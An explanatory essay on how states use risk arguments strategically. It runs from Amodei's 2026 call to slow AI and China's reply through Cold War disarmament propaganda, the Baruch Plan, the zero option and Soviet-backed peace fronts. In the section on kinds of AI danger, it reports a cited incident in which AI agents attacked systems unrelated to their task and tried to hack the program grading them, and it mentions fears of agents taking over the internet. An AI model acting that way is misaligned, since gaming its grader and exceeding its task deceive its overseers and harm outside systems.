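# How Governments Use AI Risk Arguments Against Their Rivals

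## What it means to use a risk argument strategically

Governments that compete with each other also argue about which technologies are dangerous, for advantage as well as for safety. A recent case began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that AI systems, which increasingly help to build their own successors, could escape their makers' control if nobody kept that process in check. He also wanted the United States to keep withholding advanced chips from China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). When a reporter asked for comment two days later, China's Foreign Ministry replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI (*Foreign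 Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

Amodei had made a risk argument, meaning a claim that a technology is dangerous and that someone should therefore limit it. Who has to limit it matters as much as the danger, because that party usually loses something by stopping, slowing down or admitting inspectors, and a competitor usually gains. Using such an argument strategically means making it for the advantage it brings, whether or not it is true and whether or not the speaker believes it. This doesn't have to involve lying. A minister who sincerely fears a weapon, but raises the subject this month because it will embarrass a rival, is also using the argument strategically.

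States use risk arguments strategically as part of information competition, their rivalry over what foreign and domestic audiences believe. The Russian academics Pomozova and Litvak (2025) describe AI ethics in nearly these terms in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*. They observe that the ethical principles in US, European, Chinese and Russian documents often share the same wording but serve different goals. They concede that Russia lags far behind in AI but see a good chance for it to lead like-minded countries in the argument about AI.

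### Is it true, does the speaker believe it, and who gains?

People who argue about a suspicious warning tend to confuse three questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and who gains if others believe it. The answers can occur in any combination. Suppose two companies run ferries across the same strait, and the owner of one tells the harbour master that the other's ship has a cracked hull. The owner gains because frightened passengers will change ships, whether or not the hull is cracked. The owner may have invented the crack, and an inspector may still find a real one. Or the owner may have sincerely misread a photograph of a sound hull. A mechanic on the suspect ship might correctly report the same crack and lose their job for it, in which case the warning is true and sincere but harms the speaker.

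So a warning's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the motive behind it is self-serving or honest. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which nations would hand nuclear technology to an international body with sole control of all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarship on this and similar episodes, including work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement US nuclear dominance. That suspicion was about who would gain from the plan. The bomb was still as dangerous as the Americans said, as Hiroshima had already shown.

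Much of the reaction to Amodei's essay also concerned who stood to gain from it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This is correct, and readers should know it. But the competition has no bearing on whether Amodei is right in his most alarming prediction, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, because that depends on what the agents can do.

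A speaker's motive affects how far their word can be trusted. In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic behaviour, cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice or commitment from the speaker and that outsiders cannot check. The speaker can therefore lie without penalty, but may well tell the truth if they have no reason to mislead. Suppose a ferry owner tells the harbour master that a hull is cracked, and nobody can inspect it. If the owner would report a crack whether or not there was one, the report gives the harbour master no information about the hull's condition. It doesn't show that the hull is sound, either. Any evidence that comes with the report, such as a photograph, keeps whatever value it had.

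A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, explains why a speaker might need one. If her listeners know she has reason to bluff, she cannot credibly reveal what she privately knows just by stating it, but she can do something that a bluffer would probably find too damaging. She can sink costs, spending money now that she cannot recover, or tie her hands, arranging to face a penalty later if she breaks her word. The signal works because the act is a greater burden for an insincere speaker than for a sincere one. A lavish summit on AI safety costs a cynical host as much as an earnest one, so the expense reveals little about sincerity.

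CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023. It gave licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as examples of sunk costs, and unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models as examples of tying hands. The second list seems generous, because a public statement ties a government's hands only if somebody can notice a breach and penalize the government for it. Otherwise, the statement is closer to cheap talk.

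In Amodei's essay, Anthropic committed, without waiting for competitors, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. If the access is real, a company with something to hide would risk exposure by granting it. When the essay was published, Anthropic had only promised this access. Amodei's request for chip restrictions, by contrast, requires little of Anthropic and would hamper firms that compete with it.

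### The four forms

The most visible form is open diplomacy, in which officials argue under their own names in speeches, treaty drafts and press conferences, often for an audience beyond the people present. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that governing AI should be a global effort, and in the same speech objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He was combining an appeal for cooperation with a complaint about US technology controls.

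Governments also sponsor organisations that argue on their behalf. A peace council or a committee of scientists can make the same argument as a foreign ministry and get a friendlier hearing, because listeners think it is independent. A front organisation appears independent but takes direction or money from a government or party. Its members may believe what it says, and often joined because they did, so exposing the funding shows who gains but not whether the members are sincere.

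Covert campaigns go further and hide the speaker. Their methods include forged documents, planted newspaper stories and, more recently, networks of fake social media accounts. The Soviet Union used the term "active measures" for covert or deceptive operations meant to influence politics abroad. "Influence operation" is the current general term for a coordinated attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Outsiders usually learn of these campaigns from a rival's intelligence service or a company with its own interests, so the accusation needs as much scrutiny as the campaign.

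The remaining form runs in the opposite direction, with a government or its supporters answering a critic at home by saying that the critic serves the enemy. The accusation is sometimes right about who funds the critic, but showing who gains from an argument doesn't show whether the argument is true. Private actors also use this tactic. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos on AI and finds that the one by the US investor Marc Andreessen often dismisses critics of technology as "Luddites" or "communists". The study covers only one text for each school of thought, so it documents the tactic but doesn't measure how common it is.

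In practice, the forms reinforce each other. A front organisation takes its slogan from an open proposal, and once one covert campaign is discovered, accusers can cite it for years, including against people who had no part in it.

### What the arguments are about

AI risk covers at least three different dangers. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, where a system fails or works badly for people its designers overlooked. Pomozova and Litvak cite genetic risk scores built on data from white Europeans, which can lead doctors to screen other patients too much or too little. Misuse is deliberate harm done with a working system, such as the cyberattacks and bioterrorism Amodei names. Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and that they cannot reliably stop it. As evidence for this danger, Amodei cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the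 AI platform Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. People who worry about one of these dangers often think another is exaggerated. A government can therefore warn about "AI risk" and mean the danger that its rival is most likely to cause, while the rival uses the term for a different danger.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control doesn't meet this definition, because the pilot picks the target. Software that advises a soldier doesn't meet it either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes commercial systems that assign tasks to drones and propose the steps of an attack to soldiers. Such a system is an aid as long as a soldier really makes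 the decision, though this is hard to judge when the soldier approves every proposal within seconds. Armed forces have also owned weapons for decades that can attack without a human decision, such as ship-mounted guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile with no one pressing a trigger. A broad definition would include those guns, but a government could support a ban without giving up any weapons if the definition were narrow enough to exclude everything that anybody owns. States discuss the matter in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

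### Dates, 1946 to 2026

- June 1946: the United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejects it.
- March 1950: the Soviet-backed peace movement launches the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for a ban on atomic weapons.
- 1977 to 1978: the Soviet Union campaigns against the US neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation. President Jimmy Carter defers production in April 1978.
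- December 1987: the United States and the Soviet Union sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolishes a whole class of missiles and lets each side inspect the other's sites.
- May 2014: states hold their first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons.
- April 2018: China tells the CCW that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons.
- October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
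- October 2023: China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes it as an encouraging sign in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).
- November 2023: the United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, at a summit in Britain.
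- July 2026: Xi calls in Shanghai for a global effort to govern AI.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and China's Foreign Ministry answers. Xi and President Donald Trump plan to discuss AI at a meeting on 24 September.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

A list like this groups bombs with software, but they differ in ways that affect the argument. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the standard objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. A limit on AI would burden hospitals and banks as well as armies, so a government can sincerely fear AI and still refuse the limit.

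AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that nuclear programmes have buildings and materials for inspectors to watch, while an AI developer can hide a training run and instantly copy a finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). A developer also has to build an AI system before anyone can test it for a dangerous ability. Hatz cites Baker, who thinks inspectors could manage if they concentrated on the chips, which are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. In information competition, these difficulties mean that a government that declares its rival ahead, or its rival's systems unsafe, is less likely to be proved wrong.

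*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and compete with one another to be first. The state that issued the warning in 1946 also owned the bombs, but in 2026 a company can issue one. Being believed may benefit the company's business, its country or both, and outsiders can only guess how much each matters.

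AI has also had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima, and several scholars in Hatz's review note that governments share no view of AI's dangers comparable to the one the bombing produced. Nobody in 1946 could plausibly have called the bomb's destructive power a scare story. Today a speaker who dismisses a warning about AI as fear-mongering can find many sincere experts who agree, and others, equally sincere, who do not.

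Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that past failures are instructive even where the technologies differ, and sees the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The comparison is more useful for persuasion than for treaties. An inspection regime built for uranium would have to be redesigned for software, but petitions, front organisations and forged letters work in much the same way whatever the danger.

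## Disarmament proposals written to win an audience, 1946 to 1987

A government that proposes disarmament warns of a danger, suggests a limit and publicly invites its rival to accept it. If the government wants an audience more than a treaty, a refusal may serve it better. The tactic predates the atomic bomb. Lenin's government proposed disarmament in 1922 largely to expose capitalist hypocrisy, according to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry on Russian and Soviet policy. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that because governments often negotiate to gain an advantage, arms control talks are not always a sign that two states are becoming more cooperative, though scholars still often treat them as one.

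### The joker clause

After fourteen years of failed talks between the Soviet Union and the West, the US political scientist Nogee (1960), in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, described a technique both sides had perfected. Each plan contained terms the public would like and at least one term the other side could not accept, which Nogee called the "joker". The other side had to reject the plan, and the proposer could then tell the world that its rival opposed disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier later wrote a book about such manoeuvres, *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962).

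Suppose the two ferry owners are still quarrelling about cracked hulls, and one offers to open both ships to inspection, provided that his brother-in-law is the inspector. By evening the whole harbour has heard that the other owner turned down an inspection, but hardly anyone knows about the brother-in-law. He risked nothing by making the offer, since he knew he would never have to honour it.

Jokers, terms included because the other side would reject them, help explain why the two sides seemed to move closer during the 1950s but never agreed. The Soviet Union had a considerably larger army than the United States, and in 1948 its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky proposed that all the major powers cut their forces by a third, which would have made the Soviet advantage permanent. Western governments preferred fixed ceilings, and in 1952 they suggested 1 million to 1.5 million men each for the United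 States, the Soviet Union and China. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted almost the same limits, on condition that states close their foreign military bases, which would have broken up NATO, the Western alliance. A year later Soviet negotiators were still pressing for the Western figure, but the United States rejected it and asked for 2.5 million.

Governments sometimes include unacceptable terms for reasons other than propaganda. Nogee allowed that they may have meant some of these terms, which he called jokers, as bargaining points to trade away later, and that others were left over from unsettled disputes between departments. He also thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet plans than in Western ones. That comparison needs some caution because he was an American writing during the Cold War without Soviet records, though he did find jokers on his own side.

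### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

The US plan of 1946 began as a serious proposal. In March a group of consultants finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, drafted mostly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, with the plants spread among many countries so that no state would be helpless if the system collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, see every indication that the drafters believed the plan could work. The drafters relied on openness rather than immediate punishment for enforcement, according to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

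President Harry Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a US proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch put control before disarmament. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into operation and set punishments for violations. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would have three months to destroy their bombs and six months to pass laws against violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a dispatch from New York in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

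| Order | Baruch's plan | Who gains | Gromyko's plan | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union | The United States, which learns its rival's resources and gives up little | States ratify a ban on making, keeping and using atomic bombs | The Soviet Union, because the ban falls on the only state with bombs |
| Next | The authority takes over dangerous plants, inspects the rest and has violators punished without a veto | The United States, which still has its bombs while Soviet weapons work stops | Every state destroys its bombs within three months | The Soviet Union, which has none |
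| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its know-how | The Soviet Union | Each state passes laws to punish its own violators within six months | The Soviet Union, if it keeps working in secret |

Gromyko also proposed two committees with no deadline, one to exchange scientific information and one to study ways of preventing harmful use. The first would have helped the Soviet Union almost at once, while the second might eventually have led to inspection.

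Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps in Baruch's plan as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the plan halfway through, still holding its bombs and with a good knowledge of where Soviet uranium was. Nogee adds that even if the plan had been completed, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would have been forbidden to find out. Under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have given up their whole stock, about seven bombs at the end of 1946, in return for a promise, and Stalin would in effect have been responsible for punishing Soviet violations. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

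The dispute over whether disarmament or inspection should come first doesn't prove bad faith on either side. Whoever went first ran a risk, and each government wanted the other to run it. The Baruch Plan's demand to remove the veto over punishing violators is better evidence of a joker, a term included so that the other side will reject the proposal. The demand wasn't in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the United States didn't need it, because the UN Charter already let states defend themselves together against an attacker. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said publicly in September 1946 that the veto would mean nothing once a treaty was in force, since the other signatories could still act against a violator, up to declaring war. But the Soviet Union was known to resist any change to the veto, and anyone defending it could seem to be protecting cheats. The US press was almost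 uniformly favourable to Baruch's speech, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, while delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The joker in Gromyko's proposal was that nobody would check compliance with the ban. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports his argument that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the peoples of the world would not understand a government that said "accept our plan" or no treaty at all. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records a good reply from the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925 and the major states had gone on to build up great stocks. But a simple ban had appeal, even in the United States, where polls from October 1945 found that 67% of people wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, while only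 17% supported control through the Security Council.

Both delegations watched their audiences closely. Baruch's team did not want to reject Gromyko's plan openly so soon, so they leaked to the press, through "anonymous but reliable sources", that they could not accept it. Cables from Stalin's files show that public criticism changed the Soviet proposal. Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, reports that Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, wrote in October that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not addressing control, and suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. The concession was limited because the Soviet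 Union had a veto in the Council.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and each side could publicise the other's refusal. According to UN records, the Soviet delegation thought it essential in a later debate "to expose the real reasons" for the failure.

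### Atoms for Peace, Open Skies and a world without armies

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly how destructive nuclear weapons had become, and proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The plan, Atoms for Peace, was modest and practical as diplomacy. It contained no clause obviously meant to make the Soviet Union refuse, and it let governments begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. It was also safe for the United States. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that his country could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, since the smaller Soviet stockpile would shrink proportionately more. If the Soviet Union refused, it would look ungracious.

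Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech also began a publicity campaign. The historian Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006), which draws on declassified records, treats Atoms for Peace as planned psychological warfare. C. D. Jackson, a magazine executive who advised Eisenhower on psychological warfare, helped to shape the speech, and the US Information Agency spent years promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy abroad with films, pamphlets and exhibitions. In Osgood's account, this also made a growing US arsenal easier for the public to accept. The arsenal kept growing, from more than 100 nuclear weapons in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959. But the proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which still inspects civilian nuclear plants.

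In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union objected that the plan offered inspection without disarmament. It also had much more to lose, because foreigners could already find many US bases on ordinary road maps. Within a year the United States was sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission.

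Nikita Khrushchev went further than all of these proposals on 18 September 1959. He asked the General Assembly to abolish armies, navies, air forces, war ministries and even military schools within four years. The detailed Soviet version left the elimination of nuclear weapons until last. He also offered a partial plan in case the West refused, which included withdrawing foreign troops, and therefore the Americans, from Europe. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, had presented his own three-stage plan for comprehensive disarmament the day before, but the publicity for Khrushchev's overshadowed it.

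The Soviet Union had more practical success with nuclear testing. In 1955 and again in April 1957 it called for an end to tests without mentioning a control system, which the West was certain to demand. In June 1957 it accepted international supervision, with control posts on Soviet soil. This put the United States, which wanted to go on testing, on the defensive. Washington agreed "in principle" but added a condition designed to be unacceptable to Moscow, an inspected halt to the production of bomb material. In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, just after finishing one series of tests and just before the Americans began theirs. The announcement required little sacrifice, but people were frightened of radiation, particularly in Asia, and they put pressure on the United States. It officially abandoned the production condition early in 1959 as a result, with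 test ban talks already under way in Geneva. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

### The zero option

By late 1981 the Soviet Union had deployed about 250 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each that could reach Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. It also had some 350 older SS-4s and SS-5s with one warhead each, for a total of about 1,100 warheads. The United States had no comparable land-based missiles in Europe. In December 1979 NATO had decided to install 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles there, starting in late 1983, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans marched against the plan.

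On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel all 572 planned missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. He spoke in Washington at an hour when Europeans could watch live, four days before the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, arrived in Bonn. The offer, known as the zero option, was lopsided as a trade because the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 600 existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of missiles that had not been built.

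Some of Reagan's officials thought so too. Alexander Haig, his secretary of state, wrote in his memoir *Caveat* (1984) that it was absurd to expect the Soviets to give up weapons they had already paid for and deployed in return for a promise not to deploy others. In *Deadly Gambits* (1984), a history of the negotiations by the journalist Strobe Talbott, Haig's aide Richard Burt describes the exercise as alliance management rather than arms control. The main champion of the zero option was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who favored stiff terms. Later in the decade, according to Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer*, he toughened a US offer by adding a ban on mobile intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to give up two types of missile, and the Pentagon only the Midgetman, a proposed weapon it had never much wanted.

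Soviet leaders had a strong reason to refuse, since Western protesters might stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. In July 1982 the US negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately sketched a compromise that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and ruled out Pershing IIs. Both governments rejected it. That December Yuri Andropov, who had just succeeded Brezhnev, offered to keep only 162 SS-20s in Europe, matching the number of British and French missiles, if the Americans deployed none of their new missiles. Despite the protests, West Germany's parliament voted for the missiles on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

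Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and in 1987 he agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe and then worldwide. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's sites. By June 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

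It is hard to say how much of this Reagan's offer caused. By 1987 the Americans had real missiles to trade, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race. Protest may also have mattered. In a summary of research published by Cornell University Press, a scholar credits European protests with a part in bringing about the treaty, and argues that the US movement for a nuclear freeze forced the Reagan administration to change its approach to arms control, though the freeze never became policy.

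### When the other side says yes

Gorbachev's acceptance embarrassed some people in the West. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger publicly objected in 1987, and General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander, thought Europe needed the US missiles to deter a Soviet attack even if the Soviets removed the SS-20s. But Western governments had told voters for six years that the missiles were a response to the SS-20s, so refusing their own offer would have proved the protesters right.

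A government that writes a proposal for an audience makes it hard to abandon, almost by accident, because the people it worked to reach would notice a retreat. Simple proposals are especially hard to abandon, and anybody in Bonn could understand a proposal for zero missiles. In 1956, by contrast, the United States disowned its own ceiling of 1.5 million men in a subcommittee that met in private, and few voters can have known the number. It seems to have suffered very little for the reversal.

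The audience can also make it hard for a proposal's author to drop the clause that the rival won't accept. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch oversold his position on the veto to the US public and politicians, which left him little room to compromise on it. Even if Stalin had accepted the plan, Nogee doubted that Congress would have gone along.

According to a paper put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the United States and the Soviet Union both used the Geneva nuclear and space talks, which opened in 1985, to make public proposals that each knew the other would find unacceptable. The paper adds that Western publics could be comfortable with talks that never produced an agreement. Unless its rival changes course, a government making such proposals can go on for years without learning what it would have to give up if one were accepted.

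### Disputed motives

Historians still disagree about what these governments wanted, and a critic could fairly object that the word "joker" assumes the answer. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch deliberately designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Their own list of his likely motives includes vanity, a wish to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviets cheated, and a businessman's concern for private industry.

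Much of the disagreement over whether these proposals were sincere comes from treating each one as the work of a single author with a single intention. Oppenheimer wanted the plan to succeed. Baruch would have been content without a deal, since he expected the US lead to last for decades. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and his administration kept negotiating only for the propaganda. The motives behind the zero option were also mixed. Reagan seems to have meant it literally, while some of his officials cared mainly about how it would look in Europe. A joker, a term the other side is expected to refuse, can work even when motives are mixed, provided that somebody with influence keeps it in the proposal and somebody publicises the refusal.

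The Americans' later behaviour is some guide to what they intended. They gave up the production condition in the test ban talks when it stood in the way, so it may have begun as a bargaining point. They never offered to give up the veto clause, although it did little for their security. So the clause looks more like a condition meant to make the Soviets refuse, but Zaidi and Dafoe also think that Baruch misjudged how much the veto mattered, and the record fits stubbornness on his part nearly as well as a deliberate ploy.

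The Soviet evidence is thinner. Holloway warns that Stalin and Molotov's careful work on their proposals doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible, or even wanted one. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. If Gromyko was right, dropping the veto clause would not have saved the Baruch Plan, though it would have made the Soviet refusal harder to explain.

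## Soviet-backed peace campaigns and the suspicion that fell on independent groups

When Gromyko called for a ban on atomic bombs in 1946, he was plainly speaking for a government that had none. In March 1950 a committee meeting in Stockholm, chaired by a French physicist with a Nobel Prize, called for much the same ban and claimed to speak for ordinary people everywhere. The Soviet Communist Party was behind this appeal too, but many people who signed the committee's petition did not know that.

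In *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), US officials distinguished propaganda, meaning information that reflects a government's point of view, from active measures such as front groups. By that distinction, Gromyko's speech was propaganda and the Stockholm committee was an active measure, although both made the same argument.

### The World Peace Council

The theme of the campaign came from the Cominform, a bureau that Moscow set up in 1947 to coordinate Europe's Communist parties. At its founding, the Soviet delegate Andrei Zhdanov divided the world into an imperialist camp led by the United States and a democratic camp led by the Soviet Union. A congress of intellectuals repeated the idea in Wrocław, Poland, in 1948, as did about 2,000 delegates at a congress in Paris the next spring. Another congress, in Warsaw in November 1950, founded the World Peace Council. The physicist Frédéric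 Joliot-Curie was its first president, and Picasso drew the dove that served as its symbol.

The International Department of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee directed the World Peace Council, although the council described itself as the voice of the world's peace-loving peoples. The department worked through the Soviet Peace Committee, which also sent the council money until 1991. Rob Prince, a former secretary of the council, said much of the money went on travel and lavish conferences. He added that the council had no contact with Finnish peace groups, although its headquarters were in Helsinki.

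The movement's organisers tried to control what was said at its meetings. They invited Albert Einstein to send an address to the Wrocław congress, and he wrote one in favour of world government. When his representative refused to change it, they used another of his texts without asking him. At the Warsaw congress O. John Rogge, an American lawyer who had belonged to the movement's permanent committee, said that Communists also resorted to violence, and gave Korea and Tibet as examples. Delegates booed him and he lost his seat, according to a hostile source, the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (1951). Friendlier witnesses described similar scenes. A British delegate to the 1969 assembly in East Berlin wrote that several people had meant to vote against the main resolution but found there would be no vote.

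Even so, many members were sincere, and perhaps some of their sponsors were too. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, argues that Soviet leaders promoted the council so hard in its early years because they feared an American attack.

### The Stockholm Appeal

The Stockholm petition was four sentences long. Signers demanded a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control. They declared that any government that used them first would be committing a crime against humanity, and they called on all people of good will to sign.

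The appeal was hard to object to, but its sentence on control left out inspection, which Moscow had been resisting for four years, and its sentence on first use suited the Soviet Union very well. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in August 1949, and by later estimates it owned about five in 1950 against roughly 300 American ones, while its army was much larger. The appeal would have made it a crime to stop a tank invasion with an atomic bomb, but not to launch the invasion.

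North Korea invaded the South three months after the Stockholm Appeal. The House Committee on Un-American Activities concluded that the appeal was "obviously" a smoke screen for the invasion, citing only the timing as evidence. Soviet records released since the Cold War show that Stalin had told the North Koreans before the Stockholm meeting that he was ready to help, so the idea isn't absurd. But the peace congresses began in 1948, well before he agreed to a war in Korea.

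Joliot-Curie announced 273,470,566 signatures, an eighth of the human race. A Romanian broadcast then raised the total to 600 million supporters, on the grounds that only adults had signed. The committee pointed out that 235 million of the original signatures, or 86 per cent, came from countries under Communist rule. East Germany reported 17 million signatures from a population of 18.5 million, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, announced that anyone who refused to sign was an accomplice of the warmongers. These numbers are evidence of how thoroughly those governments could organise their citizens, but hardly any evidence of what the citizens thought.

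Of the other 38 million signatures, the organisers attributed nearly 27 million to France and Italy, which had the West's two largest Communist parties. They claimed 1.35 million in the United States and only 790,277 in Britain. Nobody checked these figures either, but the American party had well under 100,000 members, so unless the US total was almost wholly invented, most of the Americans who signed were not Communists.

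### What the council condemned and excused

Somebody who couldn't see the council's accounts could still compare how it treated the two sides.

| Event | The council's response |
|---|---|
| 1956: Britain, France and Israel attack Egypt over the Suez Canal | It condemned the attack. |
| 1956: Soviet troops crush the Hungarian uprising | A conference it called in Helsinki blamed the Cold War, Hungary's own government and foreign propagandists. Delegates asked for Soviet troops to leave but did not condemn the invasion. |
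| 1961: the Soviet Union resumes nuclear tests in the atmosphere | It issued a statement justifying the tests. |
| 1968: Soviet and allied troops invade Czechoslovakia | Its secretariat rebelled, and only one delegate there supported the invasion. Moscow soon regained control. |
| 1979: Soviet troops invade Afghanistan | It called the invasion an act of solidarity against US and Chinese aggression. |

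The 1961 statement is the most damaging because the council existed to warn about nuclear weapons, yet it made an exception for the Soviet ones. That is harder to explain as a mistake than misjudging a confused war in a distant country. The Hungarian and Czechoslovak cases show that people inside a front organisation do sometimes object, but their objections seldom lasted long enough to change the council's line.

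### The neutron bomb and the NATO missiles

Soviet campaigners against the neutron bomb could work mostly in the open. In June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States planned to produce the weapon. Propagandists called it the ideal capitalist bomb because it would kill people and do less damage to buildings. The World Peace Council declared a week of action against it that August, and Carter deferred production the following April.

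Soviet-bloc officials counted Carter's decision to defer production of the neutron bomb as a triumph, and many Americans who distrusted the peace movement agreed. Both groups had a motive to exaggerate the Soviet role. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, had called the weapon a perversion of thinking within weeks of the first news reports about it, without prompting from Moscow. European governments were also reluctant to ask for the bomb in public, and Carter disliked it. Nobody has established how much of the pressure on him came from the Soviet campaign.

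Soviet campaigns next targeted the missiles that NATO decided in 1979 to place in Western Europe, and these had become the main target by September 1983, according to the State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983). The report covers only operations that had already been exposed, so it cannot show how many others there were or whether the undetected ones worked any better.

Two of the exposed operations were in Scandinavia. In October 1981 Denmark expelled Vladimir Merkulov, a KGB officer serving as second secretary at the Soviet embassy. The Danes accused him of passing money to Arne Herløv Petersen, a member of the World Peace Council's Danish affiliate, for a newspaper campaign in favour of a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons. They later dropped the case against Petersen. The next month Norway expelled a suspected KGB officer who had offered Norwegians bribes to write to newspapers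 against the missiles.

In both cases the KGB was trying to pay to promote opinions that many Scandinavians already held. Finland's president had proposed a Nordic nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1963. The secret money did not make these opinions less reasonable, but opponents of the zone could use it as an excuse to talk about Merkulov instead of the proposal.

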